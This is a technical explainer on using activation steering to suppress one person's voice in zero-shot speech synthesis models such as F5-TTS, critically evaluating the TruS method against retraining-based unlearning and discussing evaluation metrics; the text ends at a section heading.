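# Removing One Attribute by Activation Steering While Keeping the Others

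## Background: steering an activation, and what entanglement means

Activation steering changes a neural network's output by editing the numbers it computes partway through a run, without changing its trained weights. Researchers developed the technique mostly on language models, where it can make answers more or less flattering, toxic or cheerful, and have since applied it to image generators and speech synthesisers. Speech is a good test of how selective such an edit can be, because one recording carries many attributes at once: the words and the speaker's identity, accent, emotion and prosody (pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm). To stop a speech system from producing one person's voice, the edit has to remove that voice and leave everything else unchanged. Whether it can do so depends on how the network represents these attributes and on what "the voice" includes.

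### From text and a reference clip to speech

A zero-shot text-to-speech system reads text aloud in a voice that was not in its training data, using a reference clip only a few seconds long. *Cross-Lingual F5-TTS 2* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts current systems into three families. Autoregressive systems such as VALL-E turn audio into discrete tokens and predict them one at a time, much as a language model predicts words. Flow-matching systems such as F5-TTS start from noise and produce the whole utterance in parallel. Hybrid systems first predict tokens for the content, then fill in the sound. CosyVoice 2 is a hybrid, and *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) describes its second stage as a flow-matching model that takes those tokens and a speaker embedding, a single vector that summarises a voice.

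F5-TTS comes up repeatedly in work on steering speech. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *F5-TTS*, describe a run roughly like this:

1. The system converts the reference clip into a mel spectrogram, a grid with 100 frequency bands and about 94 columns, or frames, per second.
2. It joins the clip's transcript to the new text, estimates the length of the new speech from the ratio of the two texts' lengths, and pads the characters with filler symbols to match the number of frames.
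3. Starting from random noise, a neural network takes in the padded text, the reference spectrogram and the current noisy spectrogram, and outputs a velocity: which way each number in the grid should move, and how fast.
4. The system takes a small step in that direction and runs the network again, typically 32 times in all, until the noise has become a spectrogram of speech.
5. It cuts off the reference part and passes the rest to a vocoder, a second network that converts spectrograms into sound waves.

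The developers trained F5-TTS to fill gaps in recordings. They blanked out 70 to 100 per cent of the frames in a recording, mixed the original spectrogram x₁ with noise x₀ as (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, and trained the network to output the difference x₁ − x₀. A recording usually contains one speaker, so a good filling continues in the same voice, with the same accent and mood. F5-TTS therefore has no separate input for the speaker. The clip supplies voice, accent and mood together, so removing the voice requires finding it inside the network. Liu and colleagues note that a speaker embedding captures the speaker only coarsely and loses local timbre and prosody, though systems that condition only on such an embedding look easier to edit.

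### Hidden activations and directions

The main network in F5-TTS has 22 layers. For every frame of audio, each layer passes a list of 1,024 numbers to the next. This list is called a hidden activation and can be pictured as an arrow in 1,024-dimensional space. Generating ten seconds of audio in 32 steps produces more than 600,000 of these activations, and steering edits some of them.

The idea that a direction in this space can stand for an attribute goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language models. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", which suggests a shared direction for gender. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version of this idea (networks represent all their features as directions) from a weak one (they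 represent some that way). The strong version is false, because some language models place the days of the week on a circle, for example. The weak version has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues note that success with one attribute, model or layer is weak evidence about the next. Results also depend heavily on how one defines the attribute. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes (small classifiers that read an attribute off the activations) distinguished black stones from white with 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 per cent.

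A direction that reveals an attribute also may not change it when the activation is moved along that direction. Theorists have linked the two mathematically, but only for the last layer of a language model, whereas most steering happens in the middle layers. Whether a direction works for steering therefore has to be tested case by case. Tests in speech are encouraging. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering along one direction raised a classifier's probability of a male voice from 0.63 to 0.94, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 0.06. Another direction lengthened voiced speech from 3.96 seconds to 10.57, or shortened it to 2.75, with the spoken content intact.

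### The mean-difference vector and two ways to use it

The usual recipe for finding a direction is short. Run the network on examples with the attribute and on examples without it, record the activations at one layer, and take the difference of the averages:

s = average(h | attribute present) − average(h | attribute absent)

Here h is the hidden activation and s is the steering vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart et al., 2023) computed s as the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" minus "Hate". Later that year, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023, often cited as Rimsky et al., 2024) averaged this difference over hundreds of pairs, which reduces the noise from any one pair.

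Both prompts in each of their pairs contained the same multiple-choice question but ended with different answer letters. Subtracting one prompt's activation from the other's cancels what the two share, so the average difference should contain the target attribute and little else. Such closely matched pairs are rare in speech, because two people reading the same sentence differ in many ways besides the target attribute.

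There are two common ways to remove an attribute with s. The first subtracts a fixed multiple of s from the activation, giving h − a·s, where a is the strength. The second, projection removal, scales s to length 1 and then subtracts it in proportion to how much of it the activation contains, giving h − a(h·s)s. The dot product h·s, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, measures how far h extends along s.

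Take an activation with just two numbers, h = (5, 5), and a steering vector s = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Then h·s = 3 + 4 = 7. Projection removal at strength 1 gives (5, 5) − 7·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and nothing remains along s. Subtracting a fixed multiple with a = 7 gives the same answer. The two methods come apart as soon as that same a = 7 meets other activations:

| Activation h | Extent along s | After subtracting 7·s | After projection removal |
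|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 7 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (2, 1) | 2 | (−2.2, −4.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (−3.4, −6.2) | (0.8, −0.6) |

Fixed subtraction changes every activation by the same amount, even one that has none of the attribute. Projection removal subtracts only as much of the attribute as each activation contains, so it leaves an activation with none of it unchanged. The two methods give the same result only when the fixed multiple equals the amount present.

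The effect of projection removal also depends on the strength a. At a = 1 the component along s disappears, and at a = 2 it flips sign but keeps its size, so the activation becomes its mirror image. Values in between push the component past zero. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) uses a = 1.2 to suppress a person's voice in F5-TTS, which would turn the 7 in the example into −1.4.

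Projection removal also assumes that activations without the attribute should sit at zero along s. If they normally sit around 3, an activation at 0 is as unusual as one at 6. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that projection removal erases the linear trace of an attribute with the least possible disturbance when activations average to zero and vary equally and independently in all directions. Real activations generally need corrections for a nonzero average and for uneven or correlated variation, and the general solution matters for the X-ray case.

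Both edits change an activation's length as well as its direction. In the example, the length falls from about 7.1 to 1. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) studies the two effects separately in seven language models. Probes given only an activation's direction did nearly as well as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only its length did about as well as guessing. But length still affected output quality. Under strong steering, allowing a modest increase in length cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of up to 1.8. These experiments steered text models towards an attribute, so they are only suggestive about removing a voice from a speech model, but they give one reason why a strong edit can damage speech even when its direction is right.

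### Three things called entanglement

People call attributes entangled when changing one also changes another. The word covers at least three different problems, and they call for different remedies.

One is geometric, in that the directions for two attributes are not at right angles. A network has to represent far more features than it has dimensions, and according to the superposition hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises, it does so by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose that in the example above emotion lies along e = (1, 0). The cosine between e and s (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is 0.6. Projection removal therefore takes 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 units of emotion out of the activation (5, 5) along with the voice, reducing its component along e from 5 to 0.8. One could instead remove only the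 part of s at right angles to e. That gives (5, 0), which protects the emotion fully but leaves 3 of the original 7 units along s. So when directions overlap there is a loss, and a better edit can change which attribute bears it.

*DUET* (2026) directly checks this for speech and finds that the speaker and emotion directions are nearly independent in the hidden state, even though emotion and speaker identity share cues such as pitch, energy and timing. This is encouraging for steering, but a small cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, because random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about ±0.03, and later layers can still mix attributes that are separate in one layer.

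Another problem is correlation in the data. Suppose 80 per cent of the target speaker's clips are angry, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else's, and anger adds the same vector v to the activation of every angry clip. The difference between the two groups' average activations then contains 0.6·v in addition to whatever distinguishes the voice. The steering vector will therefore mix voice and anger even if the network represents them in orthogonal directions. Balanced or paired recordings fix this, but they are harder to get when the two attributes also occur together outside the sample.

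The last problem is that two attributes can overlap by definition. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) divides the cues to a person's identity into anatomical ones, such as pitch range and timbre (the colour of a voice), and behavioural ones, such as accent, habitual rhythm and pronunciation. If a speaker's rhythm is part of what identifies them, no steering vector can remove their identity and keep their rhythm, however well someone estimates it. The only solution is to decide which parts of identity to remove.

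These problems can produce the same symptom, such as flatter emotion after a voice is removed. The cases below involve different problems, and some involve more than one.

### What the measures capture and miss

Word error rate (WER) measures how accurately the speech reproduces the words of a text. A speech recogniser transcribes the output, and the wrong, missing and added words are counted as a percentage of the words in the text. A flat reading can therefore score perfectly. In tests by Chen and colleagues, real recordings scored 2.23 per cent and F5-TTS scored 2.42, so small differences at this level mean little. On another English test set, the synthetic speech had a lower WER than the real recordings, 1.83 per cent against 2.06. WER also depends partly on how easy the speech is for a recogniser to transcribe, and *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*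 (2026) suggests that WER improved after steering because the accent was weaker.

Speaker similarity (SIM) is the cosine between the speaker embeddings of the generated speech and of a reference recording. Real recordings scored only 0.69 on the first of those test sets, so the practical ceiling is well below 1. The embeddings come from models trained for speaker verification (deciding whether two recordings share a speaker), so they can omit anything that isn't needed for that decision. Carbonneau and colleagues could predict average pitch and voice quality fairly well from several common embeddings, but not speech rate or the variation in pitch and loudness. Generated audio can therefore have a low SIM and still keep a speaker's recognisable habits of speech.

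SIM is also a doubtful measure of how alike two voices sound. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared embeddings with listeners' ratings of 16,905 pairs of different speakers. Across 35 combinations of model and training objective, the rank correlation with listeners' ratings ranged from 0.08 to 0.50, and it was no higher for models that were better at verification. This matters when an edit replaces one voice with another, because we then need to know how much the new voice still resembles the old one.

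A verification system decides that two recordings come from the same person if their similarity is above a threshold. A fall in SIM from 0.65 to 0.50 changes that decision if the threshold is 0.60 but not if it is 0.30, and thresholds do not carry over between embedding models. Raising the threshold makes the system reject more genuine matches (misses) and accept fewer false ones (false alarms). The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are equal. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for a competition in disguising voices, in which an attacker tries to match disguised recordings to known speakers. An EER of 0 per cent there means that the attacker always succeeds, and 50 per cent means that the attacker can only guess.

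However, EER can change even when the voice does not. Carbonneau and colleagues split each speaker's recordings into two random groups and got the expected EER of 50 per cent when they tried to tell the groups apart. When they split the same recordings into short and long ones, the EER fell to between 30 and 39 per cent, depending on the embedding. Adding moderate white noise brought it to between 15 and 38 per cent. A steering edit that leaves a hiss in the audio could therefore lower speaker similarity even if a listener can still easily recognise the speaker.

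EER describes average privacy protection, as *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (2026) points out, so it can hide a few people who remain easy to identify. It also assumes that an attacker weighs false alarms and misses equally, but an attacker looking for one voice may accept many false alarms. According to *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026), this is one reason EER can exaggerate protection.

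The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen same-speaker pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-speaker pair. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means chance. AUC can be computed for any probe that separates two classes. Because it pools all thresholds, two systems with equal AUC can behave very differently at the strict settings a voice filter would use. AUC can also hide vulnerable individuals.

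Emotion similarity, the counterpart to SIM for emotion, is the cosine between two recordings' embeddings from an encoder trained on emotion, usually emotion2vec. It is probably the least trustworthy of these measures. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *The False Resonance* that random pairs of recordings already score between 0.92 and 0.98. They then subtracted the average embedding to spread the scores out, and tested whether a clip with the same emotion as a reference was closer to it than a clip with a different emotion. With emotion2vec on CREMA-D, a set of acted emotional recordings, the same-emotion clip was closer 63 per cent of the time when all three clips shared a speaker and wording. That fell to 44 per cent when only the different-emotion clip shared the reference's speaker, and to 3 per cent when only the different-emotion clip shared its wording (guessing would give 50).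 An edit that keeps the words can therefore keep a high emotion similarity even if it flattens the emotion. Tomashenko and colleagues instead used an emotion classifier and averaged its hit rate over four emotions. This avoids the cosine problem but is a poor measure of intensity, since mild and furious anger both count as anger.

Listening tests catch much of what the automatic measures miss. Listeners rate naturalness or similarity, usually on a five-point scale, and the average is called a mean opinion score. UTMOS, which is often used instead, is a network trained to predict such quality scores (*FC-TTS*, 2026), so it cannot show whether a particular voice or emotion survived. Human listeners also have trouble separating attributes. In *Representation of perceived prosodic similarity of conversational feedback* (2025), some participants appear to have judged the voices instead of the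 prosody, despite instructions to ignore the speaker. Sometimes the instructions combine attributes. In the speaker similarity test in *VoiceStar* (2025), listeners are told to consider timbre, accent, speaking style and recording condition together, so an edit that removed only the accent would count as changing the speaker.

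## Removing one person's voice while the model speaks

In January 2026 Lee, Shin and Lee published TruS, a method that steers F5-TTS away from one person's voice while it generates speech. The operator needs one clip of a person who has opted out, and the system then steers whenever someone tries to clone that person. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* claims that this suppresses the voice and preserves other attributes, such as prosody and emotion.

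The results support a weaker claim. Similarity to the speaker falls by a little over a quarter, which may or may not be enough to hide the speaker's identity. There is little evidence on emotion and none on prosody. But TruS takes far less compute than retraining, and fairly small experiments could settle most of the doubts about it.

### How the edit works

F5-TTS usually takes 32 flow steps through 22 layers, which gives 704 places where an edit could happen. TruS needs a direction for each place and a decision about whether to use it. Both come from comparing the opt-out speaker with an average of other people:

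1. Run F5-TTS with clips of 30 retain speakers and average their activations, separately for each layer and flow step. Lee, Shin and Lee call this average p the ID-prototype. It stands for a voice that belongs to nobody in particular.
2. Run F5-TTS with a clip of the opt-out speaker and record the activation h₀ at the same places.
3. Subtract the prototype and scale the difference to length 1. The steering vector is s = (h₀ − p) / ‖h₀ − p‖.
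4. Select the layers, and then the flow steps, where the opt-out speaker differs enough from the prototype.
5. When a request uses the opt-out speaker's voice, replace each activation h at the selected places with h − 1.2(h·s)s.

This is the usual mean-difference method, except that it compares a single speaker with an average of 30 people.

The last operation is projection removal, and a strength of 1.2 subtracts more than the whole component along s. An activation that extends 5 units along s loses 1.2 × 5 = 6 units and ends at −1, and one that extends 10 units ends at −2. Each component keeps a fifth of its original size with the opposite sign, so a probe trained on the edited activations could in principle still read it. Overshooting might still suppress more of the voice in the finished audio, because F5-TTS receives the reference clip again at every flow step, and the layers that TruS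 doesn't edit can still transmit the voice.

TruS uses the prototype to set the direction of the edit but not its size, so like projection removal, it assumes that typical activations lie near zero along s. Suppose instead that the retain speakers average 3 and the opt-out speaker is at 5. Projection removal at 1.2 moves the opt-out speaker to 5 − 6 = −1. That is 4 below the average, whereas the original activation was only 2 above it, so the edit has moved the activation further from a typical voice. Removing 1.2 times only the excess over the prototype would give 5 − 2.4 = 2.6, which is close to typical.

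Their description also leaves unclear which activations are averaged. Clips differ in length, so the method must reduce each utterance's frames to a single vector per layer and flow step. F5-TTS processes the reference clip and the new speech as one sequence. An average over the reference frames describes the person's real recording, while an average over the new frames describes the speech the model generated from it, including the words of the new text. These could give quite different steering vectors.

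A further ambiguity concerns guidance, a technique that makes the output follow its inputs more closely. At each flow step Chen and colleagues run the F5-TTS network twice, once with the clip and the text and once without them. They then exaggerate the difference between the two velocities:

v = v_with + 2(v_with − v_without) = 3·v_with − 2·v_without

If the edit shifts a run's velocity by Δ, the final velocity shifts by 3Δ when the edit changes only the run with the clip, but by only Δ when it changes both runs. The same nominal strength of 1.2 could therefore have effects that differ by a factor of three. Lee, Shin and Lee have released their code, which should show which runs the edit changes.

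The vectors are also approximate if they come from unedited runs, because the network's activations differ once editing starts. An edit in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, and an edit at an early flow step changes the spectrogram that all later steps start from.

### Choosing where to edit

TruS scores each layer by how similar the opt-out speaker's activation is to the prototype. A low score means the speaker stands out at that layer. The method selects the layers that score below the mean plus k standard deviations, then narrows down the flow steps as well. Lee, Shin and Lee use k = 1.

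Under the paper's selection rule, a larger k selects more layers, not fewer as the paper states, because it raises the threshold that a layer's score must fall below. If the 22 scores were normally distributed, k = −1 would select 3 or 4 layers, k = 0 about 11, and k = 1 about 18 or 19. The paper's ablation fits this reading, since k = −1 and k = 0 both suppressed the voice less than k = 1 did.

The remark is probably a slip, but it affects how to interpret the result. Lee, Shin and Lee take the success of k = 1 as evidence that the rule finds the signals specific to a speaker's identity. But k = 1 edits all but the few layers where the speaker looks most average, so the ablation mostly suggests that editing more layers removes more of the voice. A fairer test of the selection rule would compare it with editing the same number of layers picked at random.

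The choice of flow steps also matters because F5-TTS spaces its steps unevenly along the path from noise to speech. With the default setting, a step that is a fraction u of the way through the schedule sits at 1 − cos(πu/2) on the path, so half of the 32 steps fall within the first 29 per cent of the path. Chen and colleagues chose this spacing because the early steps lay out the rough shape of the utterance and the later ones fill in detail.

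In one test, 10 per cent of the reference spectrogram was mixed into the starting noise, and F5-TTS was asked to speak different words. With the default spacing of the sampling steps, it overrode the leaked words and spoke the requested text. With even spacing, it repeated the words of the reference. Supplying another person's clip could also override a leaked voice. So the early steps seem to determine both who is speaking and how the text lines up with the audio. Editing those steps affects the voice most, but is probably also most likely to damage the words.

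Lee, Shin and Lee also tested the prototype with 10, 30 and 50 retain speakers. For speakers in the training data, 30 gave the lowest speaker similarity and the lowest WER. For speakers outside it, 50 worked best, though it did worse than 30 on those in the training data. It's hard to see why a better estimate of the average voice would help one group and hurt the other, so the differences may be due to which people happened to be in each pool. Because they chose 30 based on these scores, the main results may also slightly overstate how well the method works.

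### How much of the voice goes away

The main tests use seen speakers from Emilia, the recordings on which Chen and colleagues trained F5-TTS, and unseen speakers from LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook readings.

The obvious comparison is with retraining. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, introduced two methods, sample-guided unlearning (SGU) and teacher-guided unlearning (TGU), that retrain a model to answer a forgotten speaker's clip with some other voice. They used VoiceBox, a flow-matching system related to F5-TTS. The table gives their original results next to those for TruS:

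| Method and model | Speakers to suppress | SIM before → after | WER before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruS on F5-TTS | Seen | 0.657 → 0.477 | 3.36 → 3.25 |
| TruS on F5-TTS | Unseen | 0.668 → 0.488 | 2.03 → 3.26 |
| SGU on VoiceBox | 10 seen | 0.708 → 0.194 | 2.1 → 2.5 |
| TGU on VoiceBox | 10 seen | 0.708 → 0.169 | 2.1 → 2.4 |
| SGU on VoiceBox | 1 unseen | 0.678 → 0.157 | 5.1 → 5.5 |
| TGU on VoiceBox | 1 unseen | 0.678 → 0.186 | 5.1 → 5.3 |

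TruS lowers similarity by 0.18 in both groups, or about 27 per cent, while the retrained models reduce it by more than 70 per cent. The models, test recordings and embedding networks differ, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap is too large to attribute to these differences without evidence that they matter that much.

Retraining can suppress the voice of a speaker who wasn't in the training data. Kim and colleagues did this for one such speaker with VoiceBox, about as well as for the ten who were in the data (last two rows of the table). One speaker doesn't establish that retraining works for everyone, but the result makes it hard to accept Lee, Shin and Lee's view that retraining is limited to speakers in the training set and that unseen speakers are an advantage of TruS.

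TruS changes WER by a negligible 0.11 points for seen speakers. For unseen speakers WER rises by 1.23 points, or about one extra error in every 80 words. That is tolerable for most uses, but it is 61 per cent more errors and much larger than the gap of about 0.2 points between F5-TTS and real recordings in Chen and colleagues' tests. The edit therefore removes or disturbs something besides the voice, at least for unseen speakers.

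### Whether 0.48 still passes as the speaker

A person who opts out presumably cares less about a 27 per cent reduction than about whether the generated voice still passes for theirs. Lee, Shin and Lee give no verification threshold, so we can't tell this directly from their numbers.

Kim and colleagues provide a rough scale for SIM by comparing 100 pairs of real recordings by the same person with 100 pairs by different people. The same-speaker pairs averaged 0.66, with the middle half between 0.57 and 0.76. The different-speaker pairs averaged 0.09, with the middle half between 0.02 and 0.17. The steered speech, at 0.48, falls between these two ranges, about two-thirds of the way from the different-speaker average to the same-speaker average. TGU's 0.169 is just inside the different-speaker range.

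Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) set explicit limits for such comparisons in *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*. They count a voice as retained if its similarity is at least 0.46 and as forgotten if it is below 0.32. Both TruS results, 0.477 and 0.488, would count as retained.

This is only suggestive, because both teams used an embedding network based on WavLM, whereas Lee, Shin and Lee cite a different one, ECAPA-TDNN. The same score can mean very different things on different networks. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) used a WavLM model and still measured a similarity of about 0.63 after swapping in a different person's clip. That would be a failure on Kim and colleagues' scale, but it's roughly what two strangers score with that model.

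A proper threshold would be easy to set. *Enkidu* (2025), which describes a way of altering recordings to protect them from voice cloning, gives the standard method. Many same-speaker and different-speaker pairs are scored with the chosen network, and the cut-off is set at the equal error rate. Doing this with ECAPA-TDNN would show what share of the steered clips still pass as the speaker.

That share would be more informative than the average. If half the clips scored 0.30 and the other half 0.66, the average would be 0.48, but half the attempts would have produced a full-strength clone. An attacker can generate a sentence twenty times and keep the best one, so the highest scores matter most. Lertpetchpun and colleagues also criticise using raw average similarity and propose AUC to check whether the scores for forgotten and retained speakers separate.

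Lee, Shin and Lee also report no listening test. Kim and colleagues had 25 people rate how similar the voices sounded, a small panel but large enough to catch an obvious failure.

### Emotion and prosody

The emotion test uses CREMA-D, a dataset of actors speaking short sentences in several moods. At first sight, the method works as intended, because speaker similarity fell from 0.217 to 0.131 while emotion similarity barely changed, from 0.732 to 0.723.

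Unedited F5-TTS scored only 0.217 on CREMA-D, compared with about 0.66 on the other two test sets, so it had barely cloned the CREMA-D speakers. By the limits Kim, Kang and colleagues use, these voices would count as forgotten before any steering. An edit that removes an attribute in proportion to how much of it is present may have had little to remove. The test therefore can't show whether the emotion survived because steering spares emotion or because the edit did very little.

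It's also unclear how much of the actors' emotion F5-TTS copied. Chen and colleagues list the lack of fine control over emotion as a limitation of their system. If the unedited speech was already rather flat, the edit could not have removed much emotion.

A score of 0.73 is hard to interpret because Lee, Shin and Lee give no score for unrelated clips. Tsai and colleagues found that random pairs of recordings can score above 0.9, so the scale in the TruS test must differ from theirs. If a neutral reading by someone else scored 0.70 on the TruS test, the unedited speech would have contained very little of the right emotion, and the fall from 0.732 to 0.723 would be a loss of over a quarter of it. If a neutral reading scored 0.20, the same fall would be trivial. The test could distinguish these cases if it included neutral readings, or expressive recordings of speakers whom F5-TTS clones well.

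For prosody, Lee, Shin and Lee measured neither pitch nor timing. Part of the timing survives regardless of steering, because F5-TTS fixes the length of the new speech before the network runs. If the speaker in the reference clip takes 6 seconds to say 60 characters, a text of 120 characters gets 12 seconds, or 8 if a faster speaker takes 4. Editing the activations cannot change this total, but it can change where the pauses fall and which words the voice stretches.

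TruS therefore preserves overall tempo, but this also means it can't remove a characteristic speaking rate, which is a clue to who someone is. SIM is unlikely to reveal this remaining clue, since common speaker embeddings capture speech rate poorly.

Pitch is harder to handle because it belongs partly to the voice and partly to the delivery. A person's average pitch helps identify them, so removing the voice should probably change it. The rises and falls around that average mark questions, stress and mood, so they should stay. One could test this by generating the same sentence from the same starting noise with steering on and off, subtracting the average pitch from each version's pitch curve, and comparing the two curves. The starting noise must be the same because F5-TTS otherwise varies its delivery between runs, even without steering.

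### What a single clip adds to the vector

A more basic problem follows from how TruS builds its steering vector. Lee, Shin and Lee didn't test for this problem, so it is inferred from the design and its size is unknown.

The activation from one clip reflects the speaker's voice, but also the words, the mood and the recording conditions. Averaging over 30 retain speakers cancels out most of these other influences. The opt-out speaker has only one clip, so all of that clip's influences remain in the difference. The vector therefore points from a typical utterance towards that specific clip, including its words and mood as well as the speaker's voice.

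A larger pool of retain speakers barely helps. Suppose each clip contributes random variation of size 1 (as a variance) from wording, mood and so on. The variation left in the difference is 1 from the single clip plus 1/N from a pool of N speakers:

| Clips of the opt-out speaker | Retain speakers | Unwanted variation in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 30 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 50 | 1.02 |
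| 10 | 30 | 0.13 |

With 30 retain speakers, about 97 per cent of the unwanted variation comes from using only one clip of the opt-out speaker. Increasing the number of retain speakers to 50 removes about 1 per cent of the unwanted variation, whereas using ten varied clips of the opt-out speaker would remove nearly 90 per cent.

An example shows what this could do to emotion. Let an activation be two numbers, voice and anger, measured from the prototype, and suppose the opt-out speaker's only clip is an angry one at (4, 3). Scaled to length 1, the steering vector is (0.8, 0.6). A vector estimated from many clips in mixed moods would be close to (1, 0). At strength 1.2 the two vectors give:

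| New speech (voice, anger) | After steering with the one-clip vector | After steering with the many-clip vector |
|---|---|---|
| Angry: (4, 3) | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, 3) |
| Calm: (4, 0) | (0.9, −2.3) | (−0.8, 0) |

The one-clip vector removes the anger from angry speech along with the voice. Calm speech keeps more of the voice than angry speech does, and it also moves 2.3 units in the direction opposite to anger. The many-clip vector does not change the mood of either.

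Voice and anger are at right angles in this example, so the damage doesn't depend on the two attributes overlapping inside the network. *DUET* finds that speaker and emotion directions are nearly independent, but that doesn't prevent the damage, because a single clip still mixes the two. A data set in which the target speaker is usually angry has the same problem, but it is more extreme with one clip because the speaker is angry in all of the data.

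The effect could be small in practice, because voice may account for most of the difference between one person's clip and the average, particularly in calm audiobook recordings. The nearly unchanged emotion score on CREMA-D fits this, although that test is weak evidence. WER for unseen speakers may have risen because the vector picked up some wording, but an edit that was too strong would explain the rise equally well.

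One could check whether a single clip is enough by computing steering vectors from several clips of the same person and measuring the cosines between them, which would take an afternoon or so. If the cosines are close to 1, a single clip is enough. If the vectors from two angry clips by different people are more similar than the vectors from an angry and a calm clip by the same person, the method is steering mood at least as much as voice. CREMA-D suits this test because the same actors repeat the same sentences in different moods.

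If this turns out to be a problem, averaging over more clips would fix it. That would make TruS only slightly less convenient, since a person who wants protection could presumably record ten sentences. An operator with only one clip could have F5-TTS clone the voice reading many different texts and average over the generated frames. This should cancel most of the effect of the wording but would keep whatever mood F5-TTS had copied from the clip.

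### Knowing when to steer

The strongest argument for TruS is practical. Retraining VoiceBox with TGU for one new request took Kim, Kang and colleagues about 29 hours on two high-end graphics processors. TruS needs 30 runs to build a prototype, which the operator can reuse, and one run for each person who opts out. Storing a vector for each of the 704 places takes about 720,000 numbers, or roughly 3 megabytes. The operator can undo the edit by deleting those vectors, and one person's vectors don't interfere with another's. With retraining, Kim, Kang and colleagues found that removing a new speaker's voice can bring back one removed earlier.

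The system steers only when the reference clip belongs to an opt-out speaker, so its output for retain speakers is identical to that of unmodified F5-TTS. TGU, by comparison, slightly lowered average similarity for retain speakers, from 0.649 to 0.631.

This perfect score depends on knowing whose voice is in the clip. An experimenter has labelled recordings, but a public service gets an audio file from a stranger and has to work out whether the voice belongs to anyone on its opt-out list. If it misses an opt-out speaker, it clones that person's voice without steering. If it wrongly flags someone else, it steers a voice it should have left alone, and Lee, Shin and Lee's guarantee for retain speakers no longer applies.

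Lertpetchpun and colleagues show that such a switch can fail badly. Using StyleTTS2, another speech synthesiser, they compared each reference clip with recordings of the speakers to be blocked. If the similarity to any recording exceeded 0.86, the default threshold for their embedding network, they swapped in a clip of someone else. With one blocked speaker, that person's similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.63, as intended. But similarity for everyone else also fell, from 0.87 to 0.63, apparently because the filter had replaced almost every clip. The AUC between the two groups was 0.50, which is chance.

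The likely cause is that the embedding network gives different speakers high similarity scores, and any single match is enough to trigger the filter. In Lertpetchpun and colleagues' test with 15 blocked speakers, speech generated from one blocked speaker's clip scored 0.91, on average, against the most similar of the other 14. A threshold of 0.86 will therefore trigger the filter nearly all the time. This is a problem with using a default threshold more than with speaker recognition in general, and a properly calibrated system should do much better. When the researchers gave the filter the true identities, retain speakers stayed at 0.87 and the AUC rose to 0.90. The AUC was still 0.91 with 100 blocked speakers.

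Even a good recogniser will wrongly flag more users as the opt-out list grows. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of matching an innocent user's voice to any given speaker on the list. With 100 speakers, it would flag 63 per cent of innocent users (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) if the errors are independent. Reducing this to 1 per cent would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000 per speaker, and a threshold that strict would miss more real matches. People whose voices resemble an opt-out speaker's would be flagged most often, and repeatedly.

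A service that recognizes a clip as belonging to someone who has opted out may not need to steer at all, since it can refuse the request or use another person's clip. In Lertpetchpun and colleagues' test with true identities, swapping the clip reduced the speech's resemblance to the blocked speaker to about the level of a stranger, which TruS may well not achieve. Unlike a swap, steering could keep the mood and delivery of the original clip. The case for TruS over these much simpler alternatives therefore depends on how well it preserves other attributes, and its evidence is weakest on that point.

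The service must also keep a way to recognise each person, most likely a speaker embedding. People who ask a company to forget their voice would then have to let it keep their voiceprint indefinitely. Kim, Kang and colleagues describe a similar paradox in retraining, where a provider that must retrain for each new request has to keep the recordings it promised to delete. An embedding reveals less than a recording, but it is still biometric data.

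Finally, TruS protects people only on systems whose operator chooses to run it. Lertpetchpun and colleagues point out that anyone with a copy of the weights can bypass it. Chen and colleagues have published the weights of F5-TTS, so a user can download the unedited model and clone whomever they like. To protect an opt-out speaker from such users, the developer would have to change the weights before releasing them.

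## Retraining the model to forget a voice

Retraining, the main alternative to steering, is a form of machine unlearning. It can adjust millions of weights in whatever combination works, while TruS removes a single direction at each place it edits. If retraining also damages the words or other people's voices, the crudeness of steering can't be the only cause of that damage.

Retraining does cause such damage, but how much depends largely on the training objective. Pushing the output away from a voice tends to ruin the speech. Training the model towards a replacement voice mostly avoids this, but the best method of this kind also discards the mood and accent of the reference clip.

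### Training towards a random voice

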